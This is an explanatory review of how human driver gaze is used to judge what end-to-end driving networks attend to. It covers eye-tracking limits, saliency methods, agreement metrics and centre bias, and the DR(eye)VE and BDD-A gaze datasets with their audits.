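# Human driver gaze as a reference for judging what driving networks attend to

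## Driver gaze, network attention and how the two are compared

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that takes in images from a car's cameras and outputs a steering angle, or a planned path for the next few seconds, without giving reasons. Older driving software used separate parts to find the cars and lane markings, predict where the cars would go, and plan a path, and engineers could test each part on its own. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) write in *Driving the Wrong Way* that replacing these parts with a single network removed the points where engineers used to check intermediate results, and that when the car drives badly, its developers gather more data and retrain, guided "mainly by best guesses".

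A developer in that position wants to know which parts of the image a decision was based on and whether they were the right parts. Human drivers are the obvious standard for judging this, because they do the same job, largely by eye, and an eye tracker can record where they look while driving. Researchers therefore draw one heatmap of where people looked and another of which image regions influenced the network's decision, then compute an agreement score, which is any number that measures how closely the two match. Some also use the gaze recordings to train the network itself, which is called gaze supervision. There is a fair amount of data for both uses. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists 74 sequences in DR(eye)VE, a dataset of gaze recorded on the road, and over 1,200 videos in Berkeley DeepDrive Attention,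 whose gaze recordings come from a laboratory.

What a good match proves is harder to say than it looks, partly because neither heatmap is quite what its name suggests.

### What an eye tracker records

People see sharply in only a small part of the visual field. The fovea, the central patch of the retina, covers about two degrees, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length, and sharpness falls off from there. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) puts the periphery, everything outside the fovea, at more than 95% of the field. The eyes compensate by resting briefly on one spot (a fixation) and then jumping quickly to the next (a saccade). Most fixations last between 100 and 600 milliseconds, according to *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (Sharma and Chakraborty, 2023).

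Where a fixation begins and ends depends partly on settings, though. The analyst chooses how long the eye must rest for the pause to count as a fixation, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos found choices from 50 to 333 milliseconds across driving studies, seldom with a reason given. Drivers' eyes also follow moving targets smoothly, and many fixation-detection programs fail to identify that movement. Eye-tracking glasses are typically accurate to within half a degree, while dashboard cameras can be off by a full degree. Sharma and Chakraborty note that most dashboard systems report only a zone, such as "windscreen" or "left mirror", which can't be used to map where in the road scene the driver looked.

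A deeper problem is that drivers can attend to something without looking at it. This is called covert attention, and an eye tracker cannot record it. Drivers also use peripheral vision. They can notice a group of pedestrians waiting at the kerb, and even which way the group is facing, without fixating on any of them, though they cannot tell one pedestrian from another. Experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane using peripheral vision alone, but they are then slow to react when the car in front brakes.

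A record of gaze leaves out things the driver used, and it also includes things the driver never took in. For example, drivers at T-junctions sometimes look towards an approaching motorcycle and pull out in front of it anyway. Accident researchers call these "looked but failed to see" errors, and an eye tracker would still log a normal fixation.

Gaze also depends on the task. Drivers told to hold a steady speed check the speedometer more often than drivers told to follow another car. People who are steering scan the scene less, and look closer to their own vehicle, than people watching a recording of a similar drive. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that the subject had no control of the vehicle in nearly a fifth of behavioural experiments. Gaze is still a useful reference because drivers' eye movements seem to follow the demands of the task to a large extent, but it is noisy even before it is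 compared with a network's attention.

### From gaze points to a human attention map

The raw gaze recording is a list of times and coordinates. Researchers turn it into a human attention map, a heatmap over the image, by pooling the gaze points of several people and smoothing them. If a single driver passed a scene only once, they have to pool that driver's gaze points from neighbouring moments instead.

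*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes the common way to turn fixations into a map of attention. Researchers place a small bell-shaped hill on each fixation, with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, and add up the hills. This width roughly matches the size of the fovea and also allows for eye-tracker error. They then divide the map by its total so that it adds up to one and each pixel holds a share of the attention. In the paper's own data, 39 people looked at each photograph for two seconds and made four to six fixations each, so each map is based on about 200 fixations. The smoothed map is a guess at where an unlimited number of viewers would have looked. The width of the hills is a choice, and changing it noticeably shifts some agreement scores.

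### Attention weights and saliency maps

On the network's side there are two quite different things that people call an attention map.

Some networks contain an attention layer, whose attention weights set how strongly the network draws on each image region. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes an early driving example. Its network shrinks the camera picture to 80 by 160 pixels and turns it into a grid of 10 by 20 positions, with 64 numbers describing each position. The attention layer gives each of the 200 positions a weight, and the weights add up to one. The network multiplies the 64 numbers at each position by that position's weight before it computes how sharply to turn. Enlarging the grid of weights to the size of the picture and smoothing it produces a heatmap.

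A bright area in that heatmap may have had little effect on the steering. In Kim and Canny's work, the network gave weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny therefore grouped the bright areas into blobs, blanked out each blob in turn, and kept only the ones whose removal changed the prediction. This step is necessary because a weight only controls how much of a position's numbers pass on to the next layer. Later layers may make little use of those numbers, which also carry information from neighbouring positions.

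Later work on transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models and many current driving models, suggests the same. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers switched off parts of a network and found that parts with high attention could have little effect on the output. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about driving planners built from many components, where internal attention may no longer correspond to the visible scene.

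A saliency map is a heatmap that estimates how much each image region affected a network's output. A separate method computes it after the network has run, so the network doesn't need an attention layer. The several families of saliency methods can produce different maps for the same decision.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if some value in the network changed slightly. The best known, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), works at the last layer that still has a spatial layout. That layer holds many small grids, each of which responds where one learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get an importance weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. The grids were 14 by 14 in the networks the method was first used on, so the result is coarse. Setting negative values to zero also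 suits the method's original use, explaining why a network labelled a picture "cat", better than it suits steering. For a steering angle, it keeps the regions that push the wheel one way and drops those that push it the other.

Relevance propagation sends the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it, according to what they contributed, until the shares reach the pixels. The total stays the same throughout, and *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares this to electric current splitting at the junctions of a circuit.

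The most direct approach is to blur, cover or delete a patch of the image, run the network again, and record how much the output changes. Doing this for every patch takes many runs, and Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM produces very similar maps with a tiny fraction of the computation. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, also mention that covering a patch can introduce visual artefacts. A grey square is unusual in a road scene, so the output may change because of the square itself. One fix is to fill the patch with realistic background.

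Yang and colleagues adapted the idea to planners that take six camera views and output a path. They search for image regions that keep the path close to the original when only those regions are visible, and that move it a long way when they are removed. Either test alone can mislead, since the first may select redundant background and the second may only show that the planner reacts badly to any disturbance. They then used three measures of how concentrated the resulting maps were to predict which planned paths would hit something. The predictions scored 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Saliency maps can therefore help predict collisions without human gaze data, so gaze is not the only available check.

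All of these maps show where a network attends but not what it represents there, a limit that Motzkus and Bernhard stress. A reader can't tell from a bright patch on a parked van whether the network represents an obstacle, the edge of the lane or a slow street. Human attention maps have the same limit.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A program that highlights every pedestrian would produce heatmaps that look sensible for any driving network, including one whose steering never depends on pedestrians.

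The terms for this problem come mostly from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the network's output depends on. The pedestrian-painting program scores high on plausibility but has no faithfulness. An accurate map can also look like nonsense if the network solves its task by a sound method that no person would think of.

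Researchers commonly measure an explanation's plausibility by its agreement with human attention. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes this as the usual proxy for plausibility in text, where explanations are compared with the words that human annotators marked as relevant. For images, *There is More to Attention* (2025) defines plausibility as the match between an explanation and a map of human gaze. It also claims that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because people will read the explanation maps.

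Judging a network's attention map by its agreement with driver gaze seems defensible for a display meant to reassure a passenger, but backwards for finding faults. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no test of faithfulness should involve human judgement, because people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful. If they already understood the network, they would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation has to work for wrong decisions as much as for right ones. If a car swerves because of a billboard, a faithful map highlights the billboard while a competent driver will be looking elsewhere, so low agreement is the correct result.

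Testing faithfulness means intervening on the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, defines the goal as a map that marks every region that substantially influences the output and no others, and reports that visual inspection is not enough to establish this. A deletion test removes regions in order of their brightness on the map and tracks how quickly the output changes. These tests also have the grey-square problem, because filling the deleted areas with a fixed value can distort the result. Sun notes that deletions may also produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree at best, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend reporting it that way.

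An agreement score involves no such intervention. It compares two heatmaps without running the network again, so it leaves open whether agreement with human gaze shows that a driving network reasons soundly or only that its explanation looks right to people.

### Five agreement scores

How closely a network's attention matches driver gaze depends partly on the metric. In what follows, H is the human attention map and M is the network's map. Both are divided into the same regions or pixels, and the values in each map add up to one.

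The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly M does as a substitute for H:

KL = Σᵢ Hᵢ · ln(Hᵢ / Mᵢ)

A divergence of zero means the maps are identical, and higher is worse. The measure favors maps that cover everything people looked at, because the ratio becomes very large where H has weight and M has almost none. Researchers add a tiny constant to keep it finite. When Bylinskii and colleagues deleted a quarter of the bright pixels from perfect maps, the divergence rose to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 for a flat map with no information in it.

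The correlation coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two maps, region by region:

CC = cov(M, H) / (σ(M) · σ(H))

Here cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. The score is 1 when the patterns rise and fall together and 0 when there is no linear relation. Missing a place people looked at lowers the score as much as highlighting a place they ignored. The same deletion of a quarter of the bright pixels only lowered this score from 1.00 to 0.85. Two papers that use different scores may therefore disagree about a map only because the scores respond differently to the same error.

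Normalised scanpath saliency goes back to the fixations themselves and skips the smoothed human map:

NSS = (1/N) · Σ (M(f) − μ) / σ

The sum runs over the N fixations f, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the network's map. A score of 1 means that the places people fixated were, on average, one standard deviation brighter than the map's mean, and 0 is chance. Maps score higher when they are bright at fixated points and dark elsewhere, since stray bright areas reduce the contrast.

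AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, treats the map as a detector of fixated points. At each possible cut-off one can plot the share of fixations above the cut-off against the share of other pixels above it, and the score is the area under that curve. An equivalent definition is easier to hold on to:

AUC = probability that M(f) > M(u)

Here f is a randomly chosen fixated point and u a randomly chosen unfixated one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC depends only on how the points are ranked, so it is high when fixated points rank above unfixated ones, and faint attention spread over the rest of the image barely lowers it.

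Intersection-over-union first turns each map into a plain region by keeping whatever exceeds some cut-off. Call the regions A and B:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

It measures how closely the outlines of two regions match, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignores all differences in brightness. The score depends heavily on the cut-off. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects, but there is no particular reason to think that figure suits gaze.

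Except for intersection-over-union, these scores are standard in research on predicting where people look in pictures, and *Evaluating Cross-Subject and Cross-Device Consistency in Visual Fixation Prediction* (2025) still lists all four among the common choices.

### Centre bias and a worked example

Drivers spend much of their time looking down the road, so their gaze tends to stay near the middle of the road view. Because of this centre bias, a central blob that is the same for every frame scores well without using any information about the scene.

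The effect can be strong in photographs. Bylinskii and colleagues tested how well a central blob and a map of one real observer's fixations each predicted where people looked. The two scored almost the same on AUC, with 0.78 for the blob and 0.80 for the observer. The blob did much better on KL divergence, where lower is better (1.24 against 6.19), because one person's few fixations leave most of the map near zero. The observer's map did better on the correlation coefficient (0.53 against 0.38) and on normalised scanpath saliency.

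A small invented case shows what this does to a driving comparison. Divide the view into four regions: road centre, pedestrian, traffic light and verge. In a routine frame the pedestrian is standing on the pavement and drivers watch the road, so the human map is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The network's map is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). A fixed central map, drawn up without any camera, is (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The traffic light and the verge match exactly and drop out, which leaves for the network

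0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.39 − 0.14 = 0.25

and for the central map, by the same sum, about 0.04.

Now the pedestrian steps off the kerb. Human gaze moves to (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) and the other two maps don't change. The network's divergence is about 0.10 and the central map's is 0.44. Here are the results for a drive with nine routine frames and one pedestrian frame, including two of the other scores. The cut-off for intersection-over-union is 0.3, and the four regions count as equal in area.

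| Score and map | Routine frame | Pedestrian frame | Average over ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (lower is better), network | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| KL divergence, central map | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Correlation, network | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Correlation, central map | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Intersection-over-union, network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Intersection-over-union, central map | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

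The central map scores better than the network on average under all three measures, but it fails on the one dangerous frame, where a pedestrian steps into the road. On KL divergence, the network has the better average only when at least about four in ten frames show a pedestrian stepping out, a proportion that hardly any real drive reaches. The network's better score on the pedestrian frame also overstates its performance. Its map was the same in both frames, so the score reflects a constant weighting of that region rather than a response to the pedestrian. If the cut-off is raised to 0.5, the network's region disappears and its intersection-over-union is zero on both frames.

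One known correction is shuffled AUC, which draws the unfixated comparison points from places where people looked in other images. Those points also cluster in the middle, so a central blob's score falls back to about 0.5. This may correct too much for driving, because the middle of the road is very often the right place to look and shuffled AUC lowers the score of a map that puts its weight there. Bylinskii and colleagues also describe information gain, which measures how much better a map predicts the fixations than a central blob does. A cruder option is to score separately the frames where human gaze left the centre, which in the example would have shown the difference between 0.10 and 0.44.

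## DR(eye)VE: gaze recorded on the road

Real drives, like the invented one, have far more routine frames than dangerous ones. A group at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy released DR(eye)VE in 2016. It was the first public dataset to record drivers' gaze in actual traffic. Eight people aged 20 to 40, seven of them men, drove in towns, in the countryside and on motorways over more than two months, in sun and rain, by day and by night. The dataset holds 74 drives of five minutes each, or about 555,000 video frames.

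Each human attention map from DR(eye)VE shows where one driver looked during about one second. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) points out that two people can't be in the same spot in the same traffic at the same moment, so the map can't average the gaze of several drivers. A simulator would let several people drive through the same scene, but the paper cites evidence that simulated driving takes less mental effort and that this affects where people attend.

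### From the driver's glasses to the roof camera

The drivers wore glasses that film the view ahead and track the pupils 60 times a second. In *DR(eye)VE*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Alletto, Palazzi and colleagues report recalibrating the glasses before every drive because the fit changed slightly each time. The glasses' video moves with the driver's head, but a driving network uses cameras fixed to the car, so the team put a wide-angle camera on the roof and mapped every gaze point onto its video.

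To do this they first lined up the two videos in time, by hand. For each pair of matching frames, a program then looked for small distinctive patches, such as the corner of a sign, that appeared in both pictures. From these it computed a homography, a rule for where any point in one picture lands in the other:

P(roof) = H · P(glasses)

P is a point's coordinates with a 1 added, (x, y, 1), and H is a 3 by 3 table of numbers. Four matched pairs of points are enough to work out H. Some matches are wrong, so the program tried many random sets of four and kept the H with the smallest overall error.

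A homography is exact only for a flat surface, such as a wall photographed from two angles, and a street is not flat. Palazzi and colleagues nonetheless found that points landed on the right object in practice. They explain this by the objects being much further from the camera than from the flat surface that the homography assumes, and they derive a limit on the error in pixels:

error ≤ 2f / (1 + (d/h) · cos θ)

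Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, d the object's distance from the camera, h its distance from the assumed surface, and θ the angle between the line of sight and a perpendicular to that surface. They take f as 350, d as at least three times h, and θ as at most 60 degrees, and conclude that the error is always below 200 pixels in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. Those values actually give a limit of 700/2.5, or 280 pixels. Either limit allows errors large enough to move the recorded gaze from a pedestrian to a parked car, so the formula is little help in judging how good the maps are.

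The last step pools the gaze points. For each frame, the program takes the points from the 12 frames before it and the 12 after it, which together make one second. It uses further homographies, this time between the roof camera's own frames, to allow for the car's movement. Then it places the usual bell-shaped hill on each point, but keeps only the height of the tallest hill at every pixel:

F(x, y) = maxᵢ N((x, y); pᵢ, Σ)

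N is the hill, pᵢ is the gaze point from frame i after the move, and Σ sets the hill's width. The team based that width on the errors the glasses made when 20 people looked at calibration patterns 5 to 15 metres away.

Taking the tallest hill instead of adding the hills up keeps a long look at the car in front from obscuring two quick glances at a traffic light. The first release of the dataset also smoothed the maps over time and lost such glances, so Palazzi and colleagues changed the method. However, the new maps show very little about how long the driver looked at something.

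### What the drivers looked at

The drivers mostly looked at the vanishing point, where the road meets the horizon. They often did not look directly at road signs, oncoming cars or pedestrians on the pavement. Palazzi and colleagues attribute this to peripheral vision. Much of what matters to a driver first appears near the vanishing point, so the driver has already seen it by the time it comes close.

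They also used a program to label every pixel as road, vehicle, person and so on, and then shrank the bright area of each map towards the fixated points. Road, vehicles and people filled a growing share of the area as it shrank, which suggests that drivers were looking at them on purpose. *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver* (Palazzi, Solera and colleagues, 2016), an earlier analysis with the same method, found that the share fell for pavements, buildings, trees and sky, probably because they were just next to whatever the driver was looking at.

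When the car was almost stationary, drivers looked at many things around them, but above 70 km/h their gaze hardly left the vanishing point. The group explained this in two opposite ways. The 2016 paper suggests that the driver's usable field of view grows at speed because fast roads have less to look at, while the 2017 paper says it shrinks because information arrives faster. An eye tracker would record the same centred gaze in both cases. Road type also confounds the comparison, since the slow frames came mainly from towns and the fast ones mainly from motorways.

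Because the maps are so centred, the team picked out the stretches in which the driver's map had a correlation below 0.3 with the average map for that drive. Annotators then sorted these 108,060 frames, about a fifth of the dataset, by hand. They marked frames as errors when the equipment or the processing had failed, and as inattentive when the driver was looking at something unrelated to driving, such as an advertisement. They marked frames as "subjective" when where the driver looked depended on the person, such as at a road sign that a visitor would read but a local would ignore. They labelled the remaining frames "acting", assuming that the driver had looked away from the centre to do something, such as turn or overtake.

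These labels catch only inattention that moves the eyes, so a driver lost in thought while staring down the road counts as attentive. The 2016 paper infers where a driver should look from where drivers did look, by assuming that they were driving thoughtfully and that their distractions followed no pattern. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, objects to this inference, warning that recorded gaze may be inadequate for teaching a model safety-critical attention because it doesn't show where drivers should have looked.

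The acting frames were useful for testing, though. Palazzi and colleagues trained a network to predict the driver's gaze from the video and compared it with a fixed map, the average of all the training maps. On the full test set, the network's correlation with human gaze was 0.56, only slightly higher than the fixed map's 0.51. The gap was larger on the acting frames, where the network scored 0.41 and the fixed map 0.22.

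They also ran a test relevant to plausibility, in which fifty people with driving experience each watched five clips that were sharp where an attention map was bright and blurred elsewhere. The map came from the real driver, the network or the fixed average. Participants could barely tell whether a clip was based on a human driver's gaze (55% correct). They rated how safe they would feel in that driver's car, and gave the network's maps higher ratings than the real driver's. The safer a clip felt, the more likely they were to mistake a computed map for a human one. If people find a computed map more reassuring than the real driver's gaze, agreement with human gaze is a doubtful measure of plausibility.

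### What an audit found

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024), in *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*, used the raw recordings to measure how far the gaze points had moved in processing. They took 1,000 random frame pairs from each drive, computed the homography ten times for each pair, and compared the results with hand-corrected positions. In most videos the median error was within 20 pixels, about 1% of the picture's width. But over 13% of the frames had outliers, and half of those were off by more than 200 pixels.

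Large errors were most common at night and in rain, when the program finds fewer reliable patches to match. Rain also leaves drops on the roof camera's lens. Errors also grew as the driver looked further to the side. Turning the head blurs the glasses' video and leaves less overlap between the two pictures, so the matching tends to fail during turns.

Blinks and saccades made up 27% of the gaze data. People see very little during either, so those points mark places the driver barely saw. Because each map pools one second of data, a single jump of the eyes towards the speedometer leaves a trail of bright spots down the road in dozens of maps. About 3% of fixations were on the car's interior, ranging from none to 10% in individual drives. The processing placed these on the road scene too, so a look at the rear-view mirror could be recorded as a look at whatever was behind it.

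The roof camera did not capture everything drivers looked at. It covers at most 120 degrees horizontally, while human vision covers about 200 without turning the head. The footage therefore leaves out the side windows and mirrors, along with any car the driver looked at through a side window as it approached from a side road.

The audit assumed that the glasses' own readings were correct, but those may be off too. In *From Laboratory to Road*, Engel and Flohr (2026) had a driver look at the number plates of other cars and say aloud which car he or she had chosen. Over 41 scenes, the glasses were off by 4.58 degrees on average, which at 40 metres is over three metres, nearly the width of a lane. Correcting for a constant offset measured indoors reduced the error to 1.10 degrees. The indoor tests also showed a larger sideways bias away from the centre of the view. This was a pilot with one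 driver and one eye tracker, so the numbers may not apply to DR(eye)VE, but they are well above the half degree usually quoted for such glasses.

### Corrected maps and a model that knows the manoeuvre

Kotseruba and Tsotsos had repaired much of the dataset a year before their audit. In *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* (2023), they found that the glasses' video and the roof video were often out of sync, by more than a second in a tenth of the drives. They realigned the videos using events visible in both, such as a traffic light changing or a wiper passing. They also removed blinks, saccades and looks at the speedometer or passengers, recomputed the homographies, and fixed the outliers by hand. When the driver looked outside the roof camera's view, they placed the gaze point at the nearest edge of the picture, which keeps the direction of the look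 but not its target.

They then tested seven existing gaze-prediction networks on the old and new maps. With the new maps, all seven did better on KL divergence and correlation. For ViNet, a general video network they had retrained on this dataset, KL divergence fell from 1.81 to 1.21 and correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.66. The paper's text states that every measure improved, but in its results normalised scanpath saliency fell for every network (for ViNet from 2.34 to 1.99). The points at the picture's edge may be part of the reason, since they count as fixations that a network has no information to predict.

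They also found a fault in the program that researchers had been using to compute KL divergence on DR(eye)VE. In one test, it gave a slightly negative value for two identical maps, when the right answer is zero. With a correct program, the score of one well-known network rose from 1.92 to 3.15. The ranking of the networks they checked stayed the same, but older published scores can't be compared with newer ones.

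Cleaner maps still don't show what the driver was about to do, which strongly affects gaze. Someone turning left across traffic looks in different places from someone driving straight through the same junction. Kotseruba and Tsotsos labelled every frame with the car's manoeuvre, the type of junction and whether the driver had to give way. They then built SCOUT, a network that predicts gaze from half a second of video and can also take such labels as input. The most useful labels were the distance to the next junction, who had priority there and which way the driver would go.

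With this information, SCOUT beat the best earlier results by 24% on KL divergence and 89% on normalised scanpath saliency. Only part of that improvement came from knowing the manoeuvre. SCOUT without any labels was already 11% and 76% better, probably because of its stronger video component. Adding the labels improved KL divergence from 1.08 to 0.92 and scanpath saliency from 3.89 to 4.17. Giving more weight to unusual frames in training achieved part of the same KL gain without labels, lowering the divergence to 1.01.

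SCOUT needs labels written by hand, which a car on the road wouldn't have. In *SCOUT+*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024) replaced them with a street map of the area around the car's GPS position, rotated to face the direction of travel. This worked about as well overall. The table gives the KL divergence on the corrected gaze maps for the main situations.

| Situation | ViNet | SCOUT, video only | SCOUT with labels | SCOUT+ with street map |
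|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 1.21 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Keeping speed and lane | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Turning or changing lane at steady speed | 1.76 | 1.62 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| Turning or changing lane while braking or accelerating | 2.08 | 1.99 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Junction without lights, right of way | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Junction without lights, giving way | 2.58 | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.56 |
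| Roundabout, right of way | 1.78 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Roundabout, giving way | 2.69 | 2.89 | 2.03 | 2.43 |

The labels improved SCOUT's predictions most where the driver had to give way. They made its predictions slightly worse at roundabouts where the driver had priority, because SCOUT had learned to predict glances at the side roads regardless of priority. The video-only version of SCOUT beat ViNet on the average over all frames but did clearly worse at junctions without lights where the driver had to give way. Anyone choosing between the two on the average alone would have picked the model that was worse at predicting drivers' checks for crossing traffic.

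With the street map and no video, SCOUT+ reached a KL divergence of 1.14, better than ViNet did with the video. A model with no view of cars or pedestrians can therefore match drivers' gaze quite well on this dataset if it has the shape of the road, which is a reason to be cautious about average scores.

### Least reliable where attention matters most

Every network in these tests did worst when the car was stopped, turning or giving way. Kotseruba and Tsotsos think the main problem is the recordings, rather than how few such moments the networks had to learn from. The drivers kept their speed and lane in about 61% of frames, turned or changed lane in less than 7%, and gave way at 159 junctions and slip roads, compared with 697 where they had priority. However, the researchers found no significant correlation between how common a situation was in the data and how well networks did on it.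 Heavy traffic doesn't explain the poor results either, since only 27% of the turning and giving-way episodes in DR(eye)VE involved another vehicle in conflict with the driver's path.

Their explanation seems largely right, because the causes they name are visible in the recordings. Drivers at a junction look through the side window at a road that the camera doesn't show, and the homography fails when they turn their heads. But gaze at junctions is probably also harder to predict in itself, because drivers have more places to check and can check them in a different order each time. The improvement from SCOUT's labels suggests that some of the difficulty came from missing information about the driver's plans.

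Suppose a car is waiting at a give-way line and the driver is looking through the side window at a part of the road to the left that is outside the picture. The network puts most of its attention on the part of that road that is still in the picture. In the original maps, the driver's gaze may appear as random spots across the scene, or the map may be blank, so the network would score badly even though it attended to the right place. The corrected map puts the gaze at the left edge of the picture, which makes the comparison fairer, but it still can't show whether the driver was looking at an approaching van or an empty road.

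The gaze record is fairly accurate on straight roads, but a fixed central map also scores well there, so a good score is little evidence that a network attends to what drivers do. Anyone using DR(eye)VE as a reference should at least use the corrected maps and report results for turns and giving way separately. A low score in those situations is a reason to look at the frames, but only weak evidence of a fault in the network.

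### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use DR(eye)VE despite these limitations. *AEGIS* (2025) calls it the only large on-road dataset to date, though *AEGIS* itself recorded gaze in a virtual-reality simulator, where different drivers can meet the same traffic. *From Scene to Object* (2026) describes it as a classic benchmark for predicting driver gaze, but *DiffAttn* (2026), a gaze-prediction model, uses four other datasets. One study compared a steering network's attention with the gaze in DR(eye)VE. Another showed its videos to people in a laboratory and found that, when the car was giving way, they kept their eyes nearer the centre than the drivers had.

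DR(eye)VE is now more often used as part of a larger dataset. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Where, What, Why*, combined it with three other gaze datasets to make W3DA, where it supplies part of the normal driving. They kept mainly frames in which the scene or the driver's attention had changed noticeably, which reduces the excess of straight-road frames. This selection could also favour bad data if the underlying maps are uncorrected, because a misplaced gaze point looks like a shift of attention. *FocusDrive* (2026), a driving planner that also predicts gaze, uses W3DA as its gaze benchmark and reports one average for all the normal-driving frames, combining turns and straight roads.

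Newer on-road recordings cover traffic that the Italian drives don't. *myEye2Wheeler* (2025) recorded scooter riders in India and compared their gaze with DR(eye)VE's. Sharma and Chakraborty (2026), in *SGAP-Gaze*, recorded 35 professional drivers in the mixed traffic of Kanpur, India, with a camera on the dashboard instead of the roof. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) draws on drives in the same city. It also had to map gaze points from an eye tracker's view to a fixed camera's, and it included a manual check that the points were placed correctly.

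## Berkeley DeepDrive Attention: gaze recorded in the laboratory

The six hours of driving in DR(eye)VE include 464 braking events and, on average, one pedestrian in every 25 frames. Recording more drives would mostly add routine driving, since drivers spend nearly all their time staying in lane or following the car in front. A group at the University of California, Berkeley therefore collected videos of cars braking in busy streets, showed them to people in a laboratory and tracked the viewers' eyes. *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive Attention, or BDD-A.

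Besides the rarity of critical moments, they had two other reasons for recording gaze in the laboratory. The first is that an eye tracker records one gaze point at a time. A driver approaching a crossing may need to keep track of two pedestrians and a changing light, and the tracker misses whatever the driver follows by covert attention. Pooling a second of gaze, as DR(eye)VE does, recovers some of this but is less accurate, because objects move during that second. The second reason is that drivers also look at trees, buildings and sky, and it is hard to tell afterwards which glances were related to driving. Recording in a laboratory also avoids the errors of mapping gaze from a moving head to a roof camera, since viewers watch the camera's footage directly.

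Other groups later recorded gaze in the laboratory too. *MEDIRL* (Baee, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019) gives the same argument about rarity for EyeCar, a set of rear-end collision videos that 20 people watched. DADA-2000 is a larger set of accident videos, also with laboratory gaze.

### The driving-instructor task

The videos came from BDD100K, a large crowd-sourced collection of dashcam recordings. Xia and colleagues picked braking events in busy areas and kept the footage from 6.5 seconds before each one to 3.5 seconds after. The clips show 4.4 cars per frame, compared with 1.0 in DR(eye)VE, and about six times as many pedestrians.

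The 45 participants each had more than a year of driving experience. Each watched 200 clips while imagining being a driving instructor in the passenger seat, and pressed the space bar whenever they would have corrected or warned the student driver. At least four people watched each clip. An eye tracker on the desk recorded the participants' gaze 1,000 times a second.

Xia and colleagues give the size of the dataset as 1,232 clips, while the public release has about 1,435. *DiffAttn* lists 926 clips for training, 203 for validation and 306 for testing, which explains the difference. The smaller figure is the total without the validation clips.

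The researchers made the maps by pooling the viewers' gaze and smoothing it across the picture and over a few neighbouring frames. Viewers look at urgent things in different orders, so one may be looking at a pedestrian while another looks at the traffic light, and the pooled map shows both. In one clip, the car has a green light but must stop sharply for two pedestrians crossing on red, and the map highlights several places at once. Pooling also gives stray glances less weight. If one viewer in four glances at a shop sign, the sign gets only about a quarter of the weight.

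Four viewers is still a small number. Each gaze map for a photograph that Bylinskii and colleagues studied was based on about 200 fixations, whereas a BDD-A map may be based on four gaze points plus those from nearby moments.

### Laboratory maps against in-car maps

To compare laboratory and in-car recording, Xia and colleagues showed laboratory viewers 200 ten-second clips from DR(eye)VE, half of them with braking. This gave each clip two maps, one from the real driver and one pooled from the laboratory viewers. A program found the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the videos, and the researchers counted how many of them each map highlighted. The laboratory maps highlighted significantly more of each. In one example, the laboratory map marks the car in front and another car that suddenly backs up, while the driver's map marks part of a building.

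A map that pools several people's gaze will usually cover more objects than one driver's map, even if everyone looks around in the same way, so the difference doesn't show that people in a laboratory are more watchful. Comparing the driver with a single laboratory viewer would have separated the effect of pooling from any difference in watchfulness. The in-car maps were also the original, uncorrected ones, so the bright patch on the building may have been a real look or a misplaced gaze point.

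Xia and colleagues considered that their viewers might have looked at more things, relevant or not. They asked 32 people online to watch a clip on its own and then with each map laid over it, and to choose the map closer to where a good driver would look. The judges chose the laboratory map in 71% of 736 trials. The researchers write that this result does not mean laboratory maps are better in general.

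Another reason for caution is that the judges, like the laboratory viewers, saw a video from a fixed camera and knew nothing else about the drive. If the driver had been checking a side road outside the picture, the in-car map would have looked wrong to the judges.

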